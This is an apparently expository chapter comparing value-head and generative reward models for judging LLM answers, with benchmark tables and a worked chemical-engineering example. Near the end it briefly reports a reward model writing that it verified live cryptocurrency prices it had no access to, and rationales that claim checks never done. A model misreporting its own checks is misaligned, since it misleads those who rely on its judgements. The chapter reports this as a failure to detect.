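Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained models to score the steps of mathematical solutions, either by regression to a number or by using the existing output layer to predict a plus sign after each good step. Regression gave lower best-of-N accuracy on both test sets, with a large gap on MATH, the harder one. This fits the idea that a new layer wastes some of what the language model has learned, but the researchers suggest other causes. Their regression method split each solution into many separate training examples, while the plus-sign method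 kept the steps together.

A value head also has to produce its score after a single pass through the network, so it can't write down that 27 °C is 300 K and use that result in a further calculation. The network can do some checking as it processes each token of the answer, so a full worked solution helps it more than a bare result does. Weak checking would likely show up as high scores for answers that read well but contain a wrong number. To test for this, the team can change one intermediate value in a correct solution, carry the error through to the end and score both versions. If the scores barely differ, the model isn't checking the calculation. Adding a written explanation may not fix this, since the models that Wang and colleagues trained to justify their choices did worse than their value-head models.

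The score comes without a reason, so an engineer who wants to know whether the Celsius error or the short explanation lowered it has to edit the answer, for example by correcting only the temperatures, and score it again. A head with several outputs helps a little, because a low correctness score narrows the search for the mistake, though it doesn't locate it. One version of Wang and colleagues' regression model gave separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and reached 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for helpfulness alone.

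Finally, the reward model can learn to rely on any feature that separates good answers from bad ones in its training data, even one unrelated to quality. Length is the best-known example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that longer answers tend to score higher because they are more likely to contain something the annotator wanted. With labels from a checker, the model could instead learn to favor short answers if the policy's wrong answers tend to be longer. The team can look for either bias by plotting score against length for correct answers to the same problem, or by padding a correct answer with harmless sentences and scoring it again. Possible remedies include adding a length penalty during training and pairing correct and incorrect answers of similar length.

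The labeller's habits can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. On difficult chat questions labelled by humans, the two models were within 2.2 points. On those labelled by GPT-4, the Skywork model was ahead by 10.8 to 19.2 points, possibly because it had learned GPT-4's preferences. The engineering team could create a similar problem by using a strong model's solutions as the correct answers and a weak model's attempts as the wrong ones. A reward model could then separate them by writing style alone and still be highly accurate on held-out pairs from the same two models.

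## Building a reward model that writes its judgement

The simplest generative reward model writes one word. Its prompt contains the problem, the answer and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability of Yes is the score. This model is almost the same as a value-head model. The two differ substantially once the generative model writes text before its verdict, and most of the work of building such a model goes into making that text useful.

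### A verdict without a rationale

To train this version, the developer takes answers labelled correct or incorrect, appends the question and the right verdict to each, and fine-tunes the language model to predict the verdict.

The output layer multiplies each token's row of weights by the hidden state $h$ at the end of the question, exponentiates the results and divides by their total to get probabilities. If $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the rows for the two verdicts, normalising over those two tokens alone gives

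$$\frac{e^{w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h}}{e^{w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h} + e^{w_{\text{no}} \cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h\big).$$

This is a value head with weights $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ and no bias. In the vessel example, where Yes had a probability of 0.04 and No had 0.92, the equivalent value-head score is $r = \ln(0.04/0.92)$, or about −3.1.

The losses are nearly the same too. For a correct answer, ordinary fine-tuning minimises

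$$-\log P(\text{Yes}) = -\log \sigma(r) - \log\big[P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})\big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of a value head. The second goes to zero once the model puts all its probability on the two verdicts, which it should learn quickly.

The weights $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ come from a model that has already seen a great many questions followed by yes or no, whereas a new value head starts from random weights. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space, so code can look up the wrong one and return a tiny, noisy probability without raising an error.

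Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, compared the two designs on mathematics and simple text-manipulation tasks. Without a rationale, the generative model did about as well as the value-head model or slightly better. This is roughly what we would expect from the algebra, especially since their value-head baseline took its score from the output for one special token. Any small advantage may not come from the Yes/No format, because they also trained the generative model to write correct solutions, which improved its judgements.

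A verdict without a rationale can still be useful. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a verifier without rationales and uses its confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. The verifier's input includes a reference answer, so it probably needs less reasoning to reach a verdict.

### Adding a rationale

With a rationale, the model first writes its reasoning $v$ about the answer $y$ to problem $p$. The software then appends the Yes/No question, and the score becomes $P(\text{Yes} \mid p, y, v)$. The same two rows of weights produce the score, but the hidden state now also depends on the reasoning, including any intermediate results.

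One example from Zhang and colleagues has an error much like the one in the vessel problem. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The task is to find the percentage of the total time she spent editing. The solution correctly totals the time as 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The value-head model scored this wrong answer 0.84. The generative model wrote that the editing time should be in hours, calculated the correct answer of 20%, and scored the solution 0.25. In another example, the value-head model scored a correct answer 0.04, while the generative model's verdict was Yes. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

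Because the model samples its rationale, a second run can give a different score. Suppose four rationales for one answer lead to Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The usual remedy is to average over the $K$ rationales:

$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid p, y, v_i),$$

which here gives 0.625. The literature calls this majority voting, although counting the verdicts would give 0.75. Averaging keeps the information about how confident each verdict was. These four scores have a standard deviation of 0.36, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.18. With 32 equally scattered scores, the standard error would be about 0.06.

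Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 rationales per answer by default, but two were enough to beat a single rationale written by always choosing the most probable token. Averaging repeated runs doesn't help a value head, because it returns the same number each time for the same answer.

Voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If the model has not learned that the gas law needs absolute temperature, almost all of its 32 rationales will approve 2.00 bar. Voting can even make the judgement worse. If the score of 0.1 came from the only rationale that identified the Celsius error, averaging it with the other scores gives the wrong answer too high a score.

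### One answer, two answers or a list

A generative model can judge one answer alone, choose between two, or score a whole list at once. The formats need different labels and suit different jobs:

| Format | Output | Labels for training | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Yes probability, or 0 or 1 | Correct or incorrect | Thresholds, filtering, rewards in training |
| Two answers | A or B, sometimes a tie | Preference pairs | Open-ended answers with no fixed solution |
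| A list | A score for each answer, such as 1 to 10 | Which answer is best | Best-of-N with a small N |

Judging one answer is the natural choice for the chemical engineering team, whose checker already labels attempts as correct or incorrect. It is also the only one of the three that can reject all sixteen attempts at a problem without relying on a comparison. A judge that must choose between 2.00 bar and 3.00 bar will pick one even if both are wrong.

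Comparisons make more sense for a question such as why a column floods, where two answers may both be acceptable but one is clearer. They become awkward with many answers. Finding the best of sixteen takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, where a single bad judgement can eliminate the best answer, or 120 if every pair is compared.

A list avoids this by putting all the answers in one prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that can score any number of answers this way. On a benchmark of chat questions with several answers each, it found the most helpful answer 62.3% of the time from a full list and 62.1% of the time from pairs. For harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% and 57.5%. The format made little difference on this benchmark,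 but a list of sixteen long engineering solutions would be a harder test.

Whole-number scores often tie, and summing several judgements helps break the ties. In one example, DeepSeek-GRM scored two code answers three times. The first answer received 8, 5 and 7, and the second received 8, 9 and 10. The first judgement was a tie, but the second answer, which was the right one, had the higher total, 27 to 20. With 32 judgements, the possible totals range from 32 to 320.

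### Prompting, then training on good rationales

The simplest option is to prompt an existing model without training it. In the 2024 experiments, Gemini 1.0 Pro judged answers this way, writing 32 rationales for each, and did worse than fine-tuned Gemma models that were generally less capable. A current model would judge far better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the team should first measure how well a prompted model agrees with the team's checker. If agreement is high, training may not be worth the effort.

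Fine-tuning requires rationales to learn from, but the team does not have to write them by hand. It can have a language model judge the labelled attempts, then keep the rationales whose verdicts agree with the checker and train the reward model to reproduce those rationales and verdicts.

This filter has a serious weakness, because a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. If a model can judge 40% of the answers and guesses on the rest, 70% of its rationales pass the filter, and three in seven of those come from guesses. The reward model would then learn to imitate reasoning that had nothing to do with the verdict.

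Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model a reference solution when it wrote the rationales. They prompted it to use this "Expected Answer" to find any erroneous step. The reference could be any generated solution that reached the correct final answer, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales, so the method did not depend on a stronger teacher. They then left the reference out of the training examples so that the reward model would get the same kind of input in training as in use. Training on rationales written with a reference produced a significantly better verifier than training on rationales written without one.

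The finished verifier still wrote "Expected Answer" lines even though it had no reference. In effect, it had learned to work out each step itself and compare. The engineering team could use the 2,000 worked solutions as references, which should be more reliable than model-generated ones.

A second filter dealt with the checker's mistakes. The researchers kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the checker's label. Suppose the checker rejects 109 kPa because the reference says 1.09 bar. The two pressures are equal, so most rationales would disagree with the label and the example would be dropped. The filter would also drop wrong answers whose errors most rationales miss, which are examples the team would like to keep.

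The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and the researchers sampled up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem, keeping the two labels balanced. They trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}},$$

where $L_{\text{verify}}$ is the loss on rationales and verdicts, $L_{\text{solve}}$ is the loss on writing correct solutions, and $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K. Learning to solve problems made the model a better judge, but giving it too much of this data made it worse. Several rationales per solution also worked better than one, possibly because the errors in different rationales partly cancel.

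On GSM8K, choosing among many answers with the 9-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of that gain comes from having many answers to choose from, so the comparison with a value-head verifier on the same answers is more informative. The next table shows the results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with verifiers trained only on grade-school problems:

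| MMLU subject | One answer (%) | Best of 32, value head (%) | Best of 32, generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage grows with difficulty, but the two hardest subjects have only about 100 questions each, so a three-point gap is weak evidence. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are stronger evidence: the generative verifier with about five solutions matched the value-head verifier with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction.

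The largest gains were on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, where a program could write flawless rationales for training. On these tasks, the verifier performed close to one that is always right. This suggests to me that the quality of the rationales limits the method more than the format does. The comparison gave the generative model 32 written judgements per answer and the value head only a single pass, so it doesn't show which performs better with equal computation.

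### Rewarding a right verdict

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy existing rationales, while reinforcement learning lets it write its own and makes the ones that lead to a correct verdict more likely. DeepSeek-GRM uses both, and its training data extends well beyond mathematics.

Many of the questions DeepSeek-GRM handles have no correct answer, so it first writes criteria, which Liu and colleagues call principles, for each question. For one programming question, it weighted correctness at 40%, code readability at 30%, edge cases at 20% and efficiency at 10%. It then critiques each answer against these criteria before giving the scores.

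A preliminary test suggested that the quality of the criteria matters more than having them at all. On difficult chat comparisons, Gemma 2 scored 59.1% without criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 68.0% with criteria from GPT-4o that had led to correct scores. Selecting those criteria required the known labels, so the 68.0% is probably inflated. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered criteria. Still, the trained DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks with its criteria and 67.5 without them.

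The first training stage is a version of the filtered fine-tuning above. An older DeepSeek model judged each set of answers three times. The researchers discarded every judgement that didn't give the best answer the top score, and dropped questions that the model judged correctly all three times as too easy. When no judgement was correct, they could name the best answer in the prompt and ask again, which they call hinted sampling. This stage used 186,000 judgements, mixed with about 1.07 million examples of general instruction-following. Without the general examples, the fine-tuned model's average fell from 68.8 to 63.3.

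In the second stage, the model judges 237,000 sets of answers and learns by GRPO. A judgement earns a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly above all the others, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, the judgement earns +1 if the predicted 0 or 1 matches the label.

Suppose the model judges the vessel problem four times and gets it right three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. GRPO turns them into 0.58 for each right judgement and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four had been right, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, which is why it helps to remove easy problems before training.

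Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8 after the first stage to 69.9. Skipping the filtered judgements and going straight from general instruction training to reinforcement learning still raised it from 66.1 to 68.7, so the filtered judgements seem helpful but not essential. The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, although a team that needs a judge for one subject could use far less data.

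### How much DeepSeek-GRM gained

Liu and colleagues also trained a value-head model with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same Gemma 2 base and the comparisons from the second stage. The benchmarks in the table include RewardBench, two parts of a benchmark called PPE, which cover human preferences and checkable correctness, and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Benchmark | Value head | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 32 votes with filter |
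|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The paper lists the value-head model's RewardBench score as 81.7, which looks like a misprint because its four category scores average 87.1. Another baseline, which compares answers in pairs, has a listed total of 87.1 but category scores that average 81.7. If the two totals were swapped by mistake, the value-head model's overall average should be 70.0, and the generative model no longer leads it when using one judgement.

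The lead with voting would remain, but it depends partly on the filter in the last column. The filter is a second reward model, with a value head, that scores each written judgement for correctness so that only the better half are counted in the vote. The paper reports that 32 plain votes gain 3.1 points over a single sampled judgement, which scores 67.9. The gain is 1.1 points over the 69.9 that the model gets by always choosing the most probable token.

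For an engineering team, the most relevant row is PPE Correctness, where the value-head model scores higher than the generative model even when the latter uses 32 filtered votes. On the programming problems in that set, DeepSeek-GRM chose the correct answer 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 68.8% for the value-head model. The researchers suggest that value heads pick up hidden features of reasoning problems, while a generative model has to reason well enough to check the answer.

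Giving DeepSeek-GRM the ground truth for each question raised its PPE Correctness score from 59.8 to 91.6, with 97.5 on mathematics and 86.6 on programming. This suggests that the model had learned how to judge but had not learned enough about the subjects. The gain is less impressive than it looks because many of these questions only require matching a final answer, which a simple checker may already do.

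In another experiment, the researchers removed the examples based on MATH from the training data, and the RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0. The biggest loss was on difficult chat questions, from 78.3 to 70.4, while reasoning fell only from 83.8 to 82.5. The model evidently learned something about judging in general from the mathematical comparisons, so a team moving from mathematics to another field has a reason to keep some of them in its training mix.

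### Choosing the starting model

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried a similar reinforcement learning method in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They first started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and report only that these attempts were unsuccessful. The method worked when they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason before answering. They conclude that this kind of reward model needs a base model that reasons first.

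DeepSeek-GRM is a partial counterexample, since it started from the pretrained Gemma 2. But it learned the whole pattern of criteria, criticism and scores in its first training stage, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces sometimes. A team with a modest budget should probably start from a reasoning model and skip that first stage.

The NVIDIA study also trained Bradley-Terry models on the same human preferences. The scores below are for models trained on all of its data. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench asks it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

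| Test | Bradley-Terry | Generative | Generative, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |

The gains are in mathematics and code, where checking means calculating, with hardly any in chat. A written rationale should help on such tasks, but a reasoning model should also beat an ordinary one on them. The two columns have different base models, so the study can't separate these explanations. The choice of data also matters. With only the English data, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher on JudgeBench, with 73.7 against 73.4 for a single generative judgement.

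Think-RM, also from 2025, emphasizes long reasoning more. It fine-tunes a generative reward model on long reasoning traces, then trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

### What goes wrong

Some judgements have no readable verdict because the model may reach its length limit, leave out a score or give one score for two answers. DeepSeek-GRM has no separate reward for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues instead used a fairly strong KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They chose a coefficient of 0.08 after trying values from 0 upwards. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks.

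If the software that reads the verdicts records a missing score as zero, a formatting error in the judgement makes the answer look terrible, and a policy in training will learn from the false score. It is safer to discard the judgement, request another and count how often scores are missing. With the Yes/No format, the software can append the final question itself, so there is always a place to read the probability.

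Judges that see several answers can also favour one position in the prompt. DeepSeek-GRM's software shuffles the answers before each judgement, so that a preference for the first position roughly cancels out over many votes. Shuffling does little for a single judgement, which may still depend on the order. A team that compares pairs can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. The share of changed verdicts also helps show how far to trust the judge. Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem.

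The hardest failure to notice is a rationale that doesn't support its verdict. In the example about Carol's song, the rationale marks the total of 7.5 hours as wrong because the solution should have converted 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, although the solution had done so. It then identifies the real error in the solution's next step. Because the verdict is right, a filter that checks only verdicts would keep the whole rationale, including the false criticism.

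Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this problem, because its reward also depends only on the result. A guess earns +1 half the time when the model gives a Yes/No verdict or chooses between two answers, but only a quarter of the time when it must pick the best of four. Longer lists therefore make it less likely that flawed reasoning is rewarded by luck, but they require longer prompts.

Giving the model the answer while it writes training rationales can make the rationales worse. Liu and colleagues found that this hinted sampling sometimes led the model to take shortcuts in its criticism, especially on reasoning tasks. Giving it a reference solution can encourage the same shortcuts. For example, "The expected pressure is 1.09 bar and the answer is 2.00 bar, so No" passes every filter on the verdict, but it doesn't teach the reward model to judge answers without a reference, as it will have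 to in use. The team should reject rationales that only compare final results and keep those that identify the use of Celsius temperatures as the error.

A reward model can also write that it checked something it had no way of checking. In one published failure, DeepSeek-GRM praised an answer for its accurate live cryptocurrency prices, though the model had no access to prices. A model judging engineering solutions could likewise approve a heat capacity it never looked up.

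To find such cases, the team can reuse the altered solutions that test a value head and check whether the rationale identifies the error. It can also edit a rationale to reach the opposite conclusion and rerun the verdict. If the probability of Yes hardly changes, the verdict was already determined before the model wrote the rationale.

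## Comparing the accuracy of the two forms

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) provides the most direct comparison because it reports results for a reward model of each form on the same task. The models had to decide whether a policy's answer to a mathematics problem agrees with a known answer. A plain text comparison fails when equal answers look different, such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. The team fine-tuned each model on about 800,000 examples, with the question, the reference answer and the policy's response as input. The value-head model output a single number, while the generative model reasoned step by step before its verdict. In manual spot checks, the value-head model was right about 84.4% of the time and the generative model about 98.5%, and the team chose the generative model for its training run.

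That is a tenfold reduction in errors, from 15.6 to 1.5 per hundred answers. *Kimi k1.5* gives no sample size, but even with 100 answers per model the gap would be more than three standard errors. The choice of answers to check matters more. If the team picked mostly answers in an unusual form, the gap would be wider than on ordinary ones. The two models also learned from separate datasets, and the value-head model's base is unknown.

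Recognising equal answers is a narrow task, but useful to the chemical engineering team. A judge has to convert units to see that 15.8 psi matches a reference of 1.09 bar, and a value head must do so in a single pass. The result is weak evidence of how well a model judges a solution when no reference exists.

### One network with and without reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, removed the doubt about base models by training one network to judge in two ways. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question and two answers. In the fast mode, the network's first token is its verdict, A or B. In the slow mode, the software appends the word "tie" to the prompt and the network reasons before it chooses. They trained the fast mode on 20,000 preference pairs, then trained the slow mode with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right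 verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

The fast mode isn't a value head, since it sees both answers at once and outputs a token. But it has to decide after a single pass, as a value head does, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of written reasoning. The hybrid rows show a combination of the two modes:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
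|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fast | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| 4B, slow | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 4B, hybrid | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| 8B, fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| 8B, slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| 8B, hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

Reasoning adds 6.6 points to the 8B model's average, but the slow mode also had a second round of training. A fairer comparison gives each mode one round. Wu and colleagues trained a slow mode by GRPO alone, and it averaged 80.6, about 3 points above the 77.4 of a fast mode with only its own training. At 4B the gap disappears because the slow mode trained this way often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench, where it scored 55.1.

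The gains from reasoning vary widely by subject. On RM-Bench, reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in code, but by less than 2 in chat and safety. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, it made no real difference to the 8B model and lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 5.6 points. This pattern makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a model calculate. A judge that writes out its work can convert gauge pressure to absolute pressure, but it can't work out the valid range of a heat-transfer correlation it never learned.

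RM-Bench also sorts its pairs by difficulty, which here refers to style. In the Easy pairs the better answer is also the more elaborate one, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the worse answer is the more elaborate. Wu and colleagues motivate their design with the observation that value-head models do better on Easy pairs and generative models on Hard ones. Their own network doesn't behave like this. The table also includes INF-ORM, an older value-head model with 70 billion parameters:

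| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B value head | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fast | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, slow | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

The slow mode is the most accurate at every level, with its largest lead on Easy pairs. INF-ORM seems to prefer elaborate answers, which raises its accuracy on Easy pairs but lowers it to below chance on Hard ones. This preference is a fault in what the model learned, and the fast mode avoids it without any reasoning.

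### When to reason

The hybrid always starts with the fast mode and uses two measures of confidence to decide whether to continue. The first is the gap between the two verdicts,

$$C_I = |P(A) - P(B)|.$$

The second, $C_T$, is the average of $-\log P$ over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B. When the network puts nearly all its probability on A and B, those other tokens have tiny probabilities and $C_T$ is high. The network reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs that the fast mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 and 15.1.

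Suppose the fast mode gives A a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.25. Then $C_I$ is 0.45, and if $C_T$ is 14, the model goes on to reason. If the probabilities are instead 0.93 and 0.05, $C_I$ is 0.88 and the model accepts A immediately.

The 8B hybrid decided 38.9% of cases immediately and used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning on every case, with about the same accuracy. It used 39.1% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench, where few cases looked easy. Its accuracy gain on JudgeBench was half a percentage point, or four cases out of 700.

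Of the 5,687 immediate verdicts, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of those. Wu and colleagues calculate that the rule sent 95.8% of the correctable errors to the slow mode, but the exact rate is doubtful because their tables disagree on the number of correctable errors (1,523 in one, 1,803 in another). The rule can't help when the fast verdict is confident and wrong.

Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the slow mode corrected the fast mode's verdict in 25.7% of cases and overturned a correct one in 18.1%. Two judges with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes would disagree almost exactly as often, though Wu and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the modes complement each other.

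### The case for value heads

The strongest evidence for value heads comes from models trained on far more data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them to train value-head models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their Qwen3-8B model averages 83.2 on the three benchmarks above, one point below the slow mode with the same base. It is ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench and 5.6 points behind on RM-Bench. It averages 5.6 points more than the fast mode, so training on 1,300 times as much data raised accuracy nearly as much as reasoning did.

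Training Llama-3.1-8B on the same 26 million pairs produced a much better model, which scored 96.4 on RewardBench, 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, an average of 89.7. Wu and colleagues describe their hybrid's 84.3 as state of the art, but their table includes only the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. That makes sense for comparing methods on one base, but it leaves out a value-head model that scores more than five points higher than theirs.

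JudgeBench separates its questions by type, which makes it easier to see what data and reasoning each contribute. The last row is a general reasoning model from early 2025 that acts as a judge without special training:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fast | 62.6 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, slow | 61.9 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Skywork value head, Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
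| Skywork value head, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

Both Skywork models beat o3-mini on knowledge, while o3-mini is far ahead on reasoning and coding. The coding column has only 42 pairs, so each is worth 2.4 points, but the pattern fits the RM-Bench results by subject. More preference data can teach a model facts and standards it lacked, which written reasoning cannot do.

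Value heads can also be more accurate on correctness than judges that use much more compute. On PPE Correctness, the Llama-3.1-8B value head scored 83.4. J1, a generative reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.7 with 32 votes, and DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 with its filtered votes.

The amount of data is only part of the explanation. In an earlier version of the project, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, selecting pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points. Using human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, and using annotators who also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools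 added 3.2.

This is encouraging for the engineering team, because its worked solutions can supply accurate labels without annotators. At sixty pairs per problem, the team would have 120,000 pairs, but they would all come from 2,000 problems and so be much less varied than 290,000 pairs from public collections.

The unexplained gap between the two Skywork models is one reason for caution. The Llama model leads the Qwen3 model by 6.5 points over seven benchmarks, although they were trained on the same data and are nearly the same size. That data comes from more than 40 public sources and may overlap with some of the test questions, but overlap alone doesn't explain why one model benefited so much more than the other.

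### Fourteen subjects

Wu's network and the Skywork models both learned from broad collections of preferences. Lee and colleagues studied a case closer to the engineering team's, in which the labels come from known answers. They used MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include chemistry and engineering, and trained four reward models on the same base. Two were outcome models, which judge the whole solution, and two were process models, which judge every step. Each pair had one value-head model and one generative model. The training data had 16 answers to each question, all from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

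In best-of-N selection, the generative outcome model did best overall and didn't fall notably behind in any subject. The two value-head models performed about equally well, and the generative process model was the weakest. The result held for base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and for answers from four other policies, the largest of which had 70 billion.

The order was different in mathematics, where the value-head process model beat the value-head outcome model, and both generative models beat both value-head models. A team that chose its reward model from mathematics results would have been right to prefer a generative model but might have wrongly added step-by-step scoring.

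Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the trouble with process models. First, longer solutions have more steps that a model can wrongly reject. If it rejects 2% of correct steps, a solution with 10 correct steps passes 82% of the time, but one with 40 passes only 45%. Second, process models treat every step after a mistake as wrong, so they reject solutions that recover from an early error. Such solutions made up about 15% of the cases in a mathematics benchmark.

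The other explanation is that the generative process model had less training data, with 94,000 rationales against 172,000 for the outcome model. A rationale for the process model was kept only if its verdicts on the steps matched labels from another language model, and rationales for long solutions rarely passed this filter. The engineering team's first reward model should therefore probably judge whole solutions, even though the team's reference solutions show every step.

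The researchers also trained separate models for each subject, using only that subject's data, and compared them with the models trained on all 14. Both value-head models became much less accurate, while the generative models lost only a little accuracy and improved in some subjects. The engineering team has only 2,000 problems in its own field, so it has good reason to try a generative model. If it uses a value head, it should mix in data from other subjects.

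However, the generative models had help that the value heads didn't. Their training rationales came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than twice the size of the largest base model in the study. These rationales showed how to check a solution, whereas the value heads learned only from labels of whether a solution was right. Some of the generative models' apparent efficiency with small datasets may come from the larger model's knowledge. At test time, each generative score was also the average of 10 judgements in the multi-subject experiments and 16 in mathematics.

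### Do generative models generalise better?

Liu and colleagues write in their survey that generative reward models usually do better than value-head models on unfamiliar data. They cite nine comparisons from two studies that used the same base model for both forms, and the generative model did better in all nine. One study is *Generative Verifiers*. The other trained process models on mathematics and tested them on physics questions and programming problems, among other tests.

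The generative model was more accurate on average, but these results don't show that it generalises better. If reasoning made a judge more robust, its lead should grow outside the training domain. The average lead was 4.7 points in the five comparisons within the training domain and 5.4 in the four outside it. That 0.7-point difference is not meaningful, because the groups are so small and most of the value-head scores are read from graphs. The largest gain was on unfamiliar material, the physics questions, where accuracy rose from 64 to 73%. But as a share of the value head's errors, the average gain was smaller outside the training domain, at about 13% compared with 18% within it.

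Lee and colleagues' single-subject experiment doesn't settle the question either, because they trained and tested each model on the same subject. The experiment therefore measured how well the models learn from little data. Their tests with other policies changed the style of the answers but not the subject.

The most systematic test of unfamiliar data concerns critics, which predict how likely a policy is to finish a partial solution correctly. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained a value-head critic and a generative critic to forecast the success of the same fixed policy. They then measured the mean squared error of the forecasts on four sets of problems. The training data came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains general science questions:

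| Shift from training data | Test set | Generative error | Value-head error | Absolute fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepScaleR | 0.0531 | 0.0666 | 0.0135 | 20.3% |
| Mild | MATH500 | 0.0796 | 0.1311 | 0.0515 | 39.3% |
| Moderate | AIME 2024 | 0.0249 | 0.0524 | 0.0275 | 52.5% |
| High | GPQA | 0.0300 | 0.0583 | 0.0283 | 48.5% |

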